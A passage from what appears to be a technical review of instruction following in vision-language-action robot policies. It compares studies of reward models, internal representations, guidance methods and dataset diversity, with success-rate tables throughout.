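Judged by success rate alone, all three would have seemed satisfactory. On a real robot, policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% with the simulator's check. The policies learned only one instruction, so the experiment tests the reward, not whether a VLA would start following instructions. The problem would probably be worse with several instructions, because a reward that barely distinguishes two drawers cannot train a policy to tell them apart.

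A reward model's output can also change when it shouldn't. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the goal while keeping the robot's trajectory fixed, and finds that some models then change their label from success to failure.

Luo and colleagues' remedy works in simulation. After each attempt, they move all objects not mentioned in the instruction back to their starting places, render the images again and score the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns little reward, because the new images show it back in its starting position. In one stacking task, training on Robometer's ordinary scores had raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69%. Training on the corrected scores eliminated these failures and raised success from 19% to 82%.

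They also propose a check to run before training, which is to label a few hundred attempts by the initial policy and compare the average reward for acting on the wrong object with the average for the outcomes that this mistake could replace. If the mistake earns a higher average reward, training should make it more common. This prediction held in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it in advance. The check needs far fewer labels than training does, but someone has to record which object the robot acted on.

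## If a policy represents the instruction internally, does the instruction control its actions?

Rewards depend on what the robot does, but many of the other methods work on the policy's internal features, which can represent the instruction without affecting the robot's actions. Goal binding requires that the features distinguish one instruction from another, that the policy link the name in the instruction to the right object in the image, and that this link determine the movement. Researchers have examined these steps by reading the features of trained policies and by changing them while the robot acts.

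### A new request in a familiar scene

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes has six objects within reach, including the usual target. They changed the instruction to name one of the other five and kept everything else the same. They also gave the two VLAs instructions of this kind in six real scenes. They counted an attempt when the robot clearly approached or handled an object.

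| Setting and policy | Instructed object: attempted | Instructed object: completed | Usual object: attempted | Usual object: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation: GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation: FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation: LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot: π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
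| Real robot: GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The real-robot percentages are consistent with 120 trials per policy. In simulation, the training data included every object, so unfamiliar objects do not explain the failures. Learning to predict video did not help the world action models.

Jiang and colleagues also gave the policies nonsensical instructions and counted how often they still completed the original task. In one version, random nouns such as "volcano" replaced the nouns in the instruction. In the other, an unrelated sentence replaced the whole instruction. These are the results for π0.5:

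| LIBERO suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

The results with unrelated sentences show that language affects what π0.5 does. Substituting random nouns seems to do almost no harm, but this is weak evidence about whether the policy needs the target's name, because the list of words to replace leaves out "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "juice", "dressing" and "stove". Five of the ten targets in LIBERO-Object would therefore keep their full names, and several instructions in LIBERO-Goal would still identify their tasks.

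### What the features contain

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the VLAs represented the new request internally by training linear classifiers, called probes, on the average features of the instruction's words. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. This test was easy to pass because the instructions differed only in the object's name, so a probe could succeed by recognising the word even if the policy did not represent where the object was.

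The same features also identified the scene almost perfectly, and most of that information must have come from the image. Fine-tuning made the scene information more prominent. Jiang and colleagues split π0.5's instruction features into 12 components and found that, after fine-tuning, every component depended less on the object and more on the scene at every layer they analysed from the second onwards.

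They then checked whether the new words affected the action while the network was still computing it. At each layer and denoising step, they used the model's own output layers to convert the unfinished features into an action â, and compared it with the action â₀ under the original instruction:

D = (1/d) ‖â − â₀‖²,

where d is the number of action values. In all four models, an unrelated sentence generally changed the action most, then the name of another visible object, then the name of an absent one. But D measures only the size of a change. An action can change a lot without moving any closer to the milk. The analysis also used just one successful episode per model.

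In attention measurements by Jiang and colleagues, instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the measured input to π0.5's action expert on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and about 2% on RoboTwin. In one example, the target in the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the misdirected attention caused the mistake.

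That example may be unusual. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* measured where an object's name directs a policy's attention after the object moves. Averaged over nine objects, π0.5's attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image. BBQ sauce was an exception, as its name directed little extra attention to the right object. For π0, the nine-object average was only 0.8 times the image average, so names generally did not direct attention to their objects.

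The two papers also disagree about π0.5's behaviour. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, when the instruction named a different object, the gripper first closed at that object's usual place in 157 of 200 trials, and at the usual place for the scene's original task in only 36. LIBERO-Object uses only two places for its targets, so these may have been the same spot in many of Jiang and colleagues' trials, which could explain part of the disagreement. The distinction matters because a policy that goes to the named object's usual place is using the instruction to choose where to reach, even though it isn't using it to find the object.

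### Two routes from the words to the action

The instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two routes. The action expert can use image features that already contain information from the words, or it can attend to the words directly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* blocked each route separately in LIBERO-Object scenes where the named object had swapped places with another.

With both routes open, the gripper first closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64, and raised task success from 15 to 81. The count of 64 leaves out two of the five tasks, where a memorised movement could have reached the object by accident. So the policy could locate the moved object and was already using that information, but the direct route sent the arm back to the object's old place.

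When the objects stayed in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference: the robot still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. *VLA-Trace* (2026) had found much the same on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. In those scenes, both routes direct the robot to the same place, so training doesn't favor either one.

When the direct route is blocked, the instruction tokens contribute nothing directly to the action, yet the robot follows the instruction better. A small attention share therefore doesn't prove that the words have little control, and a method that raises the share may strengthen the wrong route. Similarly, Gerigk and colleagues' attention penalty raised the language share without always removing the shortcut.

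The paper turns the two blocks into a form of guidance. Let v be the normal flow-matching velocity, v_g the change in v caused by letting the main camera's image features read the object names, and v_d the change caused by letting the action expert read the instruction. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) follows

v + a v_g − b v_d,

with a = 5 and b = 1. It amplifies the route through the image and cancels the direct one. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), by contrast, amplifies the whole effect of the instruction. The table compares them on LIBERO-PRO, without the Long suite. "Reach" is the share of trials in which the gripper first closes on the instructed object.

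| Version of π0.5 | Objects moved: reach | Objects moved: success | Different task: reach | Different task: success | Ordinary LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 62.6% | 31.7% | 44.6% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| CAG, training-free | 61.1% | 29.6% | 47.7% | 32.1% | 87.7% |
| PSG | 76.5% | 44.7% | 50.4% | 34.3% | 95.2% |

PSG mainly corrects memorised locations, and its gain on different tasks is modest. CAG sometimes reinforced memorised locations. When the alphabet soup was moved, CAG reduced successful reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the failed reaches went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old spot.

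### General and memorised features

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as closing the gripper, in many episodes. A memorised feature tends to stay on throughout one episode, or a few episodes from the same scene. They labelled 15 features of each kind by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

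| Policy and fine-tuning data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

The shares of features classified as memorised are probably too high. The classifier relies partly on how many episodes activate a feature, and Swann and colleagues acknowledge that it mislabels some rare general features as memorised. A feature for one particular object could easily be mislabelled this way.

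Adding a feature's direction to the activations at every token strengthened that feature while the robot acted. One general feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object. Strengthening it made the robot hover over the target without grasping it. Another is active while the robot carries something. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in the soup task the robot pushed the basket out of the way. Memorised features had less predictable effects. Some pushed the arm in a fixed direction, and others seemed to trigger a memorised behaviour.

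The general LIBERO features that they describe in detail respond to a stage of the movement, whatever the object. These features are evidence that the policy can transfer how to grasp and carry, but they don't show whether it can transfer what to grasp. There may also be features for the choice of object. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues have also used features to steer which object π0.5 chooses on a real robot with an empty instruction.

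### Replacing the activations of a whole task

Grant and colleagues made much larger changes. They recorded the action expert's activations during one task and wrote them into the policy while it attempted a different task in another scene. Excluding near-ties, π0.5's actions were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the attempted task 99.6% of the time. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. They conclude that the expert holds "coordinate-bound motor programs", which replay a path to fixed positions regardless of the scene.

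The 99.6% result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The activations came from the last two of the expert's 18 layers, where the action is almost fully computed, so overwriting them is close to replaying the recorded actions. A test on a real arm supports this interpretation. After someone moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm with replaced activations still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, while the unmodified policy went to the object.

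Their changes on the language side are more relevant to goal binding. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of LIBERO-Goal trials. Restoring the vision-language model's activations from a normal run raised this to 80%. In four of the five VLAs, editing only the positions of the instruction's words restored the choice of goal, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. The representation of the instruction can therefore control the goal, at least when the scene allows several goals.

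Removing a single feature had no effect on the task in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. A feature can therefore track a concept accurately without being necessary for acting on it.

### A word that is present but has no effect

A policy can encode the word "not" without acting on it. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) told OpenVLA not to do one of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials and stalled in the rest. A probe detected "not" perfectly at layer 4, but the features that indicated the goal were much the same with and without the word. Grant and colleagues found similar behavior in π0.5, which completed the task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to. OpenVLA's fine-tuning instructions contained no negations,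 so fine-tuning didn't teach it to act differently when an instruction included "not".

Srivastava and Aqlan also tested where in the network changing the goal's representation would change the robot's behaviour. At layer 8, adding a fixed vector to the instruction's features redirected the robot to another task in 12 of 18 trials. Similar edits at layers 12 to 20, including some at the last token before the action, failed in all 158 trials. OpenVLA produces an action one value at a time. Changing the last token at layer 16 moved the first value almost all the way to the one for the new task, but the later values could still draw on the unedited instruction. Redirecting the robot from deep in the network required changing the features at every action token, which worked in 15 of 18 trials at layer 24.

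An auxiliary loss could fail in the same way. If it changes the features at one token or late in the network, a probe may detect the new goal while the rest of the action still follows the old one.

### ICBench and attention recalibration

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, tested policies' behaviour with instructions that contradict the scene. For their benchmark, ICBench, they altered 30 LIBERO tasks and ran each version 50 times. The results for the Spatial suite are below.

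| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Wrong colour for the object | 90.4% | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| Wrong colour for the destination | 96.2% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Both colours wrong | 89.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Impossible position, such as "under" for "on" | 92.4% | 97.6% | 92.4% |

The percentages show how often the robot completed the original task, so a high figure under a contradictory instruction is meant to indicate that the policy failed to follow it. Naming the wrong colour is a debatable test, because a person asked for a white bowl might reasonably hand over the only bowl there is. Completing the original task is harder to justify when the instruction gives an impossible position.

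Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR) is a remedy that works at inference and needs no training. It identifies "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention whatever the instruction means. In selected attention heads, it multiplies the attention on text sinks by 0.6 and redistributes the freed attention to the other words.

Zhang and colleagues describe IGAR as a correction for attention that favours the image, but this formula moves attention only among the text tokens. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the image, 30% to a text sink and 10% to the remaining words. After the correction, the sink has 18% and the other words have 22%, but the image still has 60%. (For π0, they use a different method based on contrasting predictions.)

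IGAR reportedly makes policies much less likely to complete the original task under contradictory instructions, preserves success under normal ones, and stops a real Franka arm from acting on inconsistent requests. The grounding score used to evaluate it is the success rate with the normal instruction minus the success rate with the contradictory one, so it rises whenever a contradiction makes the robot fail, whatever the reason. By the same formula, π0.5 would score 32 points on Spatial with Jiang and colleagues' unrelated sentences, simply because they disrupt it. None of ICBench's contradictory instructions describes a feasible alternative, so the benchmark cannot show that IGAR helps a robot pick a different object.

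### Three faults and what might repair them

A robot may reach for the wrong object because of any of three faults, each of which needs a different fix. The suggestions in this table are mostly inferred from how the methods work, because few studies have examined a policy's internal representations both before and after applying a method.

| Fault | Sign | Could help | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
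| The features do not distinguish the instructions | Changing the instruction leaves the features the same | Several tasks per scene; protecting the pretrained features | Guidance, which has no difference to amplify |
| The name is attached to the wrong object or place | The name's attention stays put when the object moves | Data in which named objects move; attention labels with varied targets | Amplifying the whole instruction |
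| The policy finds the right object, but the arm goes elsewhere | The name's attention follows the object and the arm does not | PSG; demonstrations or rewards that set the old habit against the request | Another loss for predicting the instruction |

A policy's failure to represent the instruction's words seems to be the rarest fault, at least for object names, since probes recover them easily. The closest example of this fault may be in the DeLock experiments, where ordinary fine-tuning seems to have left the visual encoder unable to distinguish two positions.

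Direct evidence supports treating the other two faults differently. When the soup or butter was moved, π0.5's attention followed it, and both parts of PSG improved reaching. The name "BBQ sauce" was not firmly linked to its object, and neither part helped. Blocking the direct route also did not help π0, in which names were generally not linked to their objects. Even when the policy identifies the right object, the signal may be too weak. When the target had moved more than 30 cm, PSG reached it in 50% of trials, but pushing the arm in the target's true direction raised this to 81%.

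For trained methods, researchers have to guess the fault from behaviour. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested Residual Semantic Steering, which combines paraphrase training with guidance, and APT, which trains the action expert on images first. On LIBERO-Object with the objects moved, the gripper first closed on the right object in 78.8% of trials with Residual Semantic Steering, 12.4% with APT and 22.0% with π0.5. But when the instruction was for a different task, APT did somewhat better than π0.5, with 50.1% against 44.6%.

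One explanation is that paraphrases weaken the link between an exact sentence and a stored location, while APT makes the policy depend more on its instruction without breaking that link. If so, Residual Semantic Steering would be more useful for goal binding than its own tests with damaged sentences suggested. But APT's different vision-language model may also contribute. Blocking the two routes in each trained policy would show whether the direct route still steers the arm toward the old location.

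## Does more diverse robot data make these methods unnecessary?

Most of the faults described so far arise because each scene in the training data comes with only one task. A large enough dataset might remove this cause by pairing similar scenes with many tasks, and special losses, guidance and rewards would then be only temporary fixes. Large-scale training can also mix robot data with captions and questions about web images, which may help a policy retain the meanings of words.

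### Four ways to enlarge a dataset

Suppose a dataset has 100 scenes, each with ten demonstrations of one task, all labelled with the same sentence. The comparison below shows how four ways of growing this dataset change an observer's uncertainty about the instruction and about the behaviour after seeing the opening image. The instruction can never add more information about the behaviour than the smaller of these two uncertainties.

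| Change | Uncertainty about the instruction | Uncertainty about the behaviour | Most the instruction can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many demonstrations of the same tasks | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ten times as many scenes, each with one task | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Eight wordings for each task | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four tasks in every scene | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

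The limit rises only with the number of tasks per scene. But this calculation assumes that the policy can tell every training scene apart. The best argument for scale is that scenes don't have to be identical for the instruction to be useful. If operators load the sink in some of a thousand similar kitchens and fill a drawer in others, a kitchen's appearance is a poor guide to the task. A policy could still memorise what happened in each kitchen, but following the instruction would probably be a simpler rule.

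### Following instructions in new homes

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence, the company that develops π0 and its successors, trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version trained on the same number of distinct samples, so those with more locations had more varied data but not more of it. The robot then had to pick up a named object in an unfamiliar kitchen and put it in a drawer or sink. It chose the right object more often as the number of training locations grew, and improved faster on familiar kinds of object than on new ones. Each new home also brought new household items, so the experiment does not separate the effect of visual variety from that of a wider range of objects and tasks.

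Physical Intelligence's summary of *π0.5* (2025) gives figures for versions trained without one source of data. These include the follow rate, the share of cases in which the robot did what the prompt asked.

| Training data | Familiar objects: follow rate | Familiar objects: success | New kinds of object: follow rate | New kinds of object: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
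| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full model scored higher on new kinds of object than on familiar ones, so the two sets of trials probably differed in difficulty, but models can still be compared within each set. Web data added 14 points to the follow rate for new kinds of object and made no difference for familiar ones. Robot data from other homes added 61 points for new kinds of object.

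These tests require the policy to choose between objects, but it had never seen the kitchens, so it had no learned behavior there to override. LIBERO-CF tests the opposite case, a familiar scene in which the policy has always done one thing. Scores on whole cleaning tasks are even weaker evidence, because π0.5 did nearly as well when it received only a general command, such as "clean the bedroom", as when it first generated a specific next step. The image and the general command were evidently enough for it to work out most of the steps.

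### Reversing a habit with π0.7

*π0.7* (2026) tested whether the company's later model could follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In the demonstrations, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and moved food from the fridge to the microwave. At test time, the instructions asked for the reverse. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks. It also followed instructions more often than they did in 14 scenarios in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, each with three to six instructions in sequence.

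The reversed tasks are the best evidence for scaling up robot data, because they pair familiar objects with destinations that contradict the demonstrations. But π0.7 also has a separate world model that can turn the current view and the instruction into a picture of the desired result, which the policy uses as a goal. The microwave task depended on these pictures, so at least in that case, the policy's robot data was not enough on its own.

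A controlled comparison helps separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. One policy was trained without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short tasks that were not in the training data, even though both had the same amount of data.

More data can even hurt performance. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), naively merging all the sources does not give good results. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make the policy worse unless each one was labelled with its speed and quality. With the labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew. Like FineVLA's detailed descriptions, the labels distinguish behaviours that one short instruction would otherwise cover.

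π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at trained tasks and in 60% to 80% at new ones. It is hard to be sure which tasks are new, though. After the robot learned to load an air fryer under spoken guidance, the developers searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related data from DROID. The company also ran all these tests itself, and π0.7 differs from π0.6 in its data, prompts and design, so the improvement over earlier models does not measure the effect of data alone.

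### Knowledge insulation

Large-scale training can also damage the language ability that a policy inherits. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed knowledge insulation to protect the vision-language model from the noisy gradients of a new action expert. It has three parts:

1. Convert each recorded action chunk into discrete tokens and train the vision-language model to predict them, as it would predict words.
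2. Keep training the same model on images and text from the web.
3. Train the action expert by flow matching on the model's features, but stop its gradient from reaching the model.

The action expert draws on the vision-language model through attention, which uses two sets of features called keys (K) and values (V). If Q holds the action expert's own queries, the insulated part of the attention is

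softmax(Q sg[K]ᵀ) sg[V],

where sg is the same stop-gradient operation that LangForce uses. The action expert can still use the features, but its errors cannot change them. The discrete and continuous versions of the action cannot attend to each other, so neither prediction can copy the other. At run time, only the action expert produces movements.

Driess and colleagues tested the method by asking a robot to put specific items in a kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar setting. The insulated policy followed instructions better than policies that let the gradient through. Freezing the vision-language model instead did not work because its features were not suited to robot control, and a frozen version scored 0% at folding shirts. In other tests, a policy without insulation also followed instructions well if it kept training on web data, so insulation and web data seem to protect much the same ability.

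Training with both kinds of action takes about 20% more computation, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform similarly at clearing a table. The method has since become common, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as a refinement that applies across designs. The first version of π0.5 achieved something similar in two stages, by learning discrete actions before it had an action expert. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), it kept its ability to follow language better than π0 did, even without a blocked gradient.

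Insulation does not remove the vision shortcut. Driess and colleagues describe their policy's language following as "still far from perfect" and suspect that correlations in the training data are the cause. This is plausible, because protecting the meaning of "spoon" does not train the policy to use the word when the scene already identifies the task. In APT's tests, insulating a policy trained in a single stage brought no consistent benefit.

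### How separate datasets create shortcuts

Many general-purpose policies train on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the opening images of episodes from 27 of its sub-datasets, using pretrained networks. They found little variety within each sub-dataset and little overlap between them. By their measure, even DROID, which its creators designed to be diverse, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than common image datasets. The instructions in different sub-datasets were more alike than the images, since most involve similar actions such as picking up or opening something.

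A policy can therefore recognise the laboratory from the image and use it to narrow down the task. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different sub-dataset.

They explain this with a simple model. Two sub-datasets of equal size have different tasks ℓ and different camera views c, and within each one the task and the view are independent. They measure the correlation in the combined data by the normalised mutual information, which is

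2 I(ℓ;c) / [H(ℓ) + H(c)] = 4 / (C + 4).

C is the sum of four entropies, those of the tasks and the views in each of the two sub-datasets. The view always identifies the sub-dataset, so it provides exactly one bit of information about the task, which means I(ℓ;c) = 1. The two entropies in the denominator sum to 2 + C/2, which gives the result.

With one task and one view per sub-dataset, C is zero and the correlation is at its maximum of 1. The correlation falls to 0.5 if each sub-dataset has either four equally common tasks and one view, or one task and four views. But the policy needs the instruction to choose a task only in the four-task case, where knowing the view leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the task. In the four-view case, the view determines the task.

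A second formula covers sub-datasets that share some tasks and views. Its upper limit on the correlation falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain the same tasks and views, which is too low if the proportions differ. Suppose 90% of the episodes in one sub-dataset have task A and, independently, 90% have view A, while both figures are 10% in the other. In the combined data, view A comes with task A 82% of the time, so the view is still a useful shortcut.

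### Testing and repairing the shortcut

Xing and colleagues built pairs of small datasets from LIBERO-Spatial, each with its own camera views and object positions. They then tested MiniVLA, trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned π0 with the pairings swapped. Both relied less on the shortcut when each dataset had a wider range of views, when the two datasets' ranges were closer together, and when each dataset had more object positions with their own instructions. Reliance on the shortcut fell before success at the right task began to rise.

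Visual variety thus helped even though it does not raise the limit on what the instruction can add. It may make the cue harder to learn, as task scrubbing does. But adding views can also hurt. When the researchers increased the number of views from two to ten by giving each task its own view, MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings fell to zero. If the ten tasks were originally split evenly between the two views, this change reduced the uncertainty about the task given the view from 2.32 bits to zero.

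In a real-robot experiment, π0 was fine-tuned on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and two remedies were tested. The shortcut score is a human rating of how much the policy follows the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
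| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object is an easy and effective remedy. Each viewpoint now comes with two instructions, so the policy has to use the words. It followed them even in the combinations still missing from the demonstrations. More practice may explain part of the rise in success, but not the disappearance of the shortcut. Digitally swapping objects between the two sets of images also reduced the policy's reliance on the shortcut, in simulation and on a real robot.

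Xing and colleagues conclude that adding fragmented data can make generalisation worse, and say that π0.5 largely avoids Open X-Embodiment. However, *π0.5* lists Open X-Embodiment in its pretraining data, as part of the laboratory data from other robots. Removing that laboratory data lowered the follow rate in both sets of trials. A fragmented collection can evidently be useful within a broader mixture, even if it teaches shortcuts when used alone.

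### How varied are the instructions?

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru et al., 2026) audited the wording of several robot datasets and found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique. The table compares four of these datasets with ALFRED, a household benchmark designed with more emphasis on language.

| Dataset | Instructions counted | Distinct instructions | Distinct words |
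|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (also called Fractal) | 3.7 million | 577 (0.02%) | 49 |
| BridgeData, original version | 864,000 | 11,693 (1.4%) | 1,189 |
| Language-Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 (1.8%) | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 (1.7%) | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 (79.9%) | 2,627 |

The percentages make the problem look worse than it is. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task, so its percentage could not exceed 2% even if every task had its own sentence. The totals for the larger datasets seem to include an instruction for every recorded frame, since RT-1 and Language-Table alone have far more instructions than all of Open X-Embodiment has episodes. BridgeData V2 is newer and larger than the original BridgeData but has only 60,000 trajectories, so the original must have at least one distinct instruction for about every five trajectories.

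The vocabulary is still very narrow, and some words predict others. In RT-1, the robot is often told to "pick" a banana but never to "move" one, and "knock" appears mostly with cans. A policy trained on such data can infer the verb from the object, so training does little to teach it what the verb means. Fewer than 1% of commands in the audited datasets contain a negation, which may help explain why policies ignore the word "not".

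Wanna and colleagues analysed only text, so their audit does not measure the number of tasks per scene. That number can be high even with a small vocabulary, as in Language-Table.

### What survives fine-tuning

Many users adapt a general-purpose policy by fine-tuning it on their own small dataset. If that dataset has only one task per scene, the new training loss does not penalize the policy for ignoring its instructions, however varied the original data was.

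π0.5 followed 86% of instructions about familiar objects in new homes, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO it completed the instructed task in only 13.2% of LIBERO-CF trials. The robots, scenes and scoring all differ, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. But the DeLock experiments also showed lock-in after narrow fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues found that even the version of π0.5 trained on DROID failed in all 20 trials to open the cabinet door with the requested label.

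Several methods try to preserve what the policy knew before:

- *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) adds two losses during fine-tuning. One limits how far the vision-language model's features drift from their pretrained state. The other trains the model to make predictions in words that match the demonstrated actions.
- *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) protects an earlier stage, when a vision-language model first learns from large robot datasets. It shields the early layers from change and mixes image captions into the training data. Users can then fine-tune the whole model.
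- *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) ties the features of the action tokens to those of a separate, frozen model that has learned from first-person videos of people handling objects.

Training the policy to match words to actions has an advantage over training it to predict the instruction, because it cannot succeed at matching just by copying its input. But if each scene has only one task, the policy can still predict both the action and its description from the image. Preserving features does not ensure that the policy uses them to control the robot, so DeLock also needs guidance for new positions.

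Pretraining on robot actions does not reliably prevent the shortcut either. In the LIBERO tests in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, SmolVLA avoided the shortcut with or without this pretraining, while π0 and π0.5 took it even though they had been pretrained on robot actions.

### The missing comparison

Supporters of scale can reasonably object that LIBERO is an extreme case, because nobody would train a household robot on one task per room. Many of these methods may be correcting a problem that their small benchmarks created. π0.5 improved when it was trained on data from more homes, and π0.7 succeeded at reversed tasks, which supports this view.

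The opposing argument is that each new use brings its own narrow dataset, and that a large dataset does not necessarily contain the right mixture. If most of its scenes have only one task, they could outweigh the more varied ones, much as the original tasks outweighed LangGap's corrective ones.

To settle the question, researchers would need to apply the same targeted method to base policies trained on increasingly large and varied datasets. The versions of π0.5 trained on 3 to 104 locations would be a good starting point. Each could be tested with and without a method such as task scrubbing, both before and after fine-tuning on the same narrow dataset. The tests would change only the instruction, not the scene. If scale makes the method unnecessary, its benefit should shrink towards zero as the number of locations grows. If the benefit disappears in the original policies but returns in the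 fine-tuned ones, then broad pretraining improves instruction following, but narrow fine-tuning undoes the improvement.

Existing results are mixed. Counterfactual Action Guidance helped π0.5 much more than π0, perhaps because π0.5's broader pretraining gave the guidance more to amplify. But task scrubbing worked more reliably on π0. The two models were also trained differently, so neither result isolates the effect of data.
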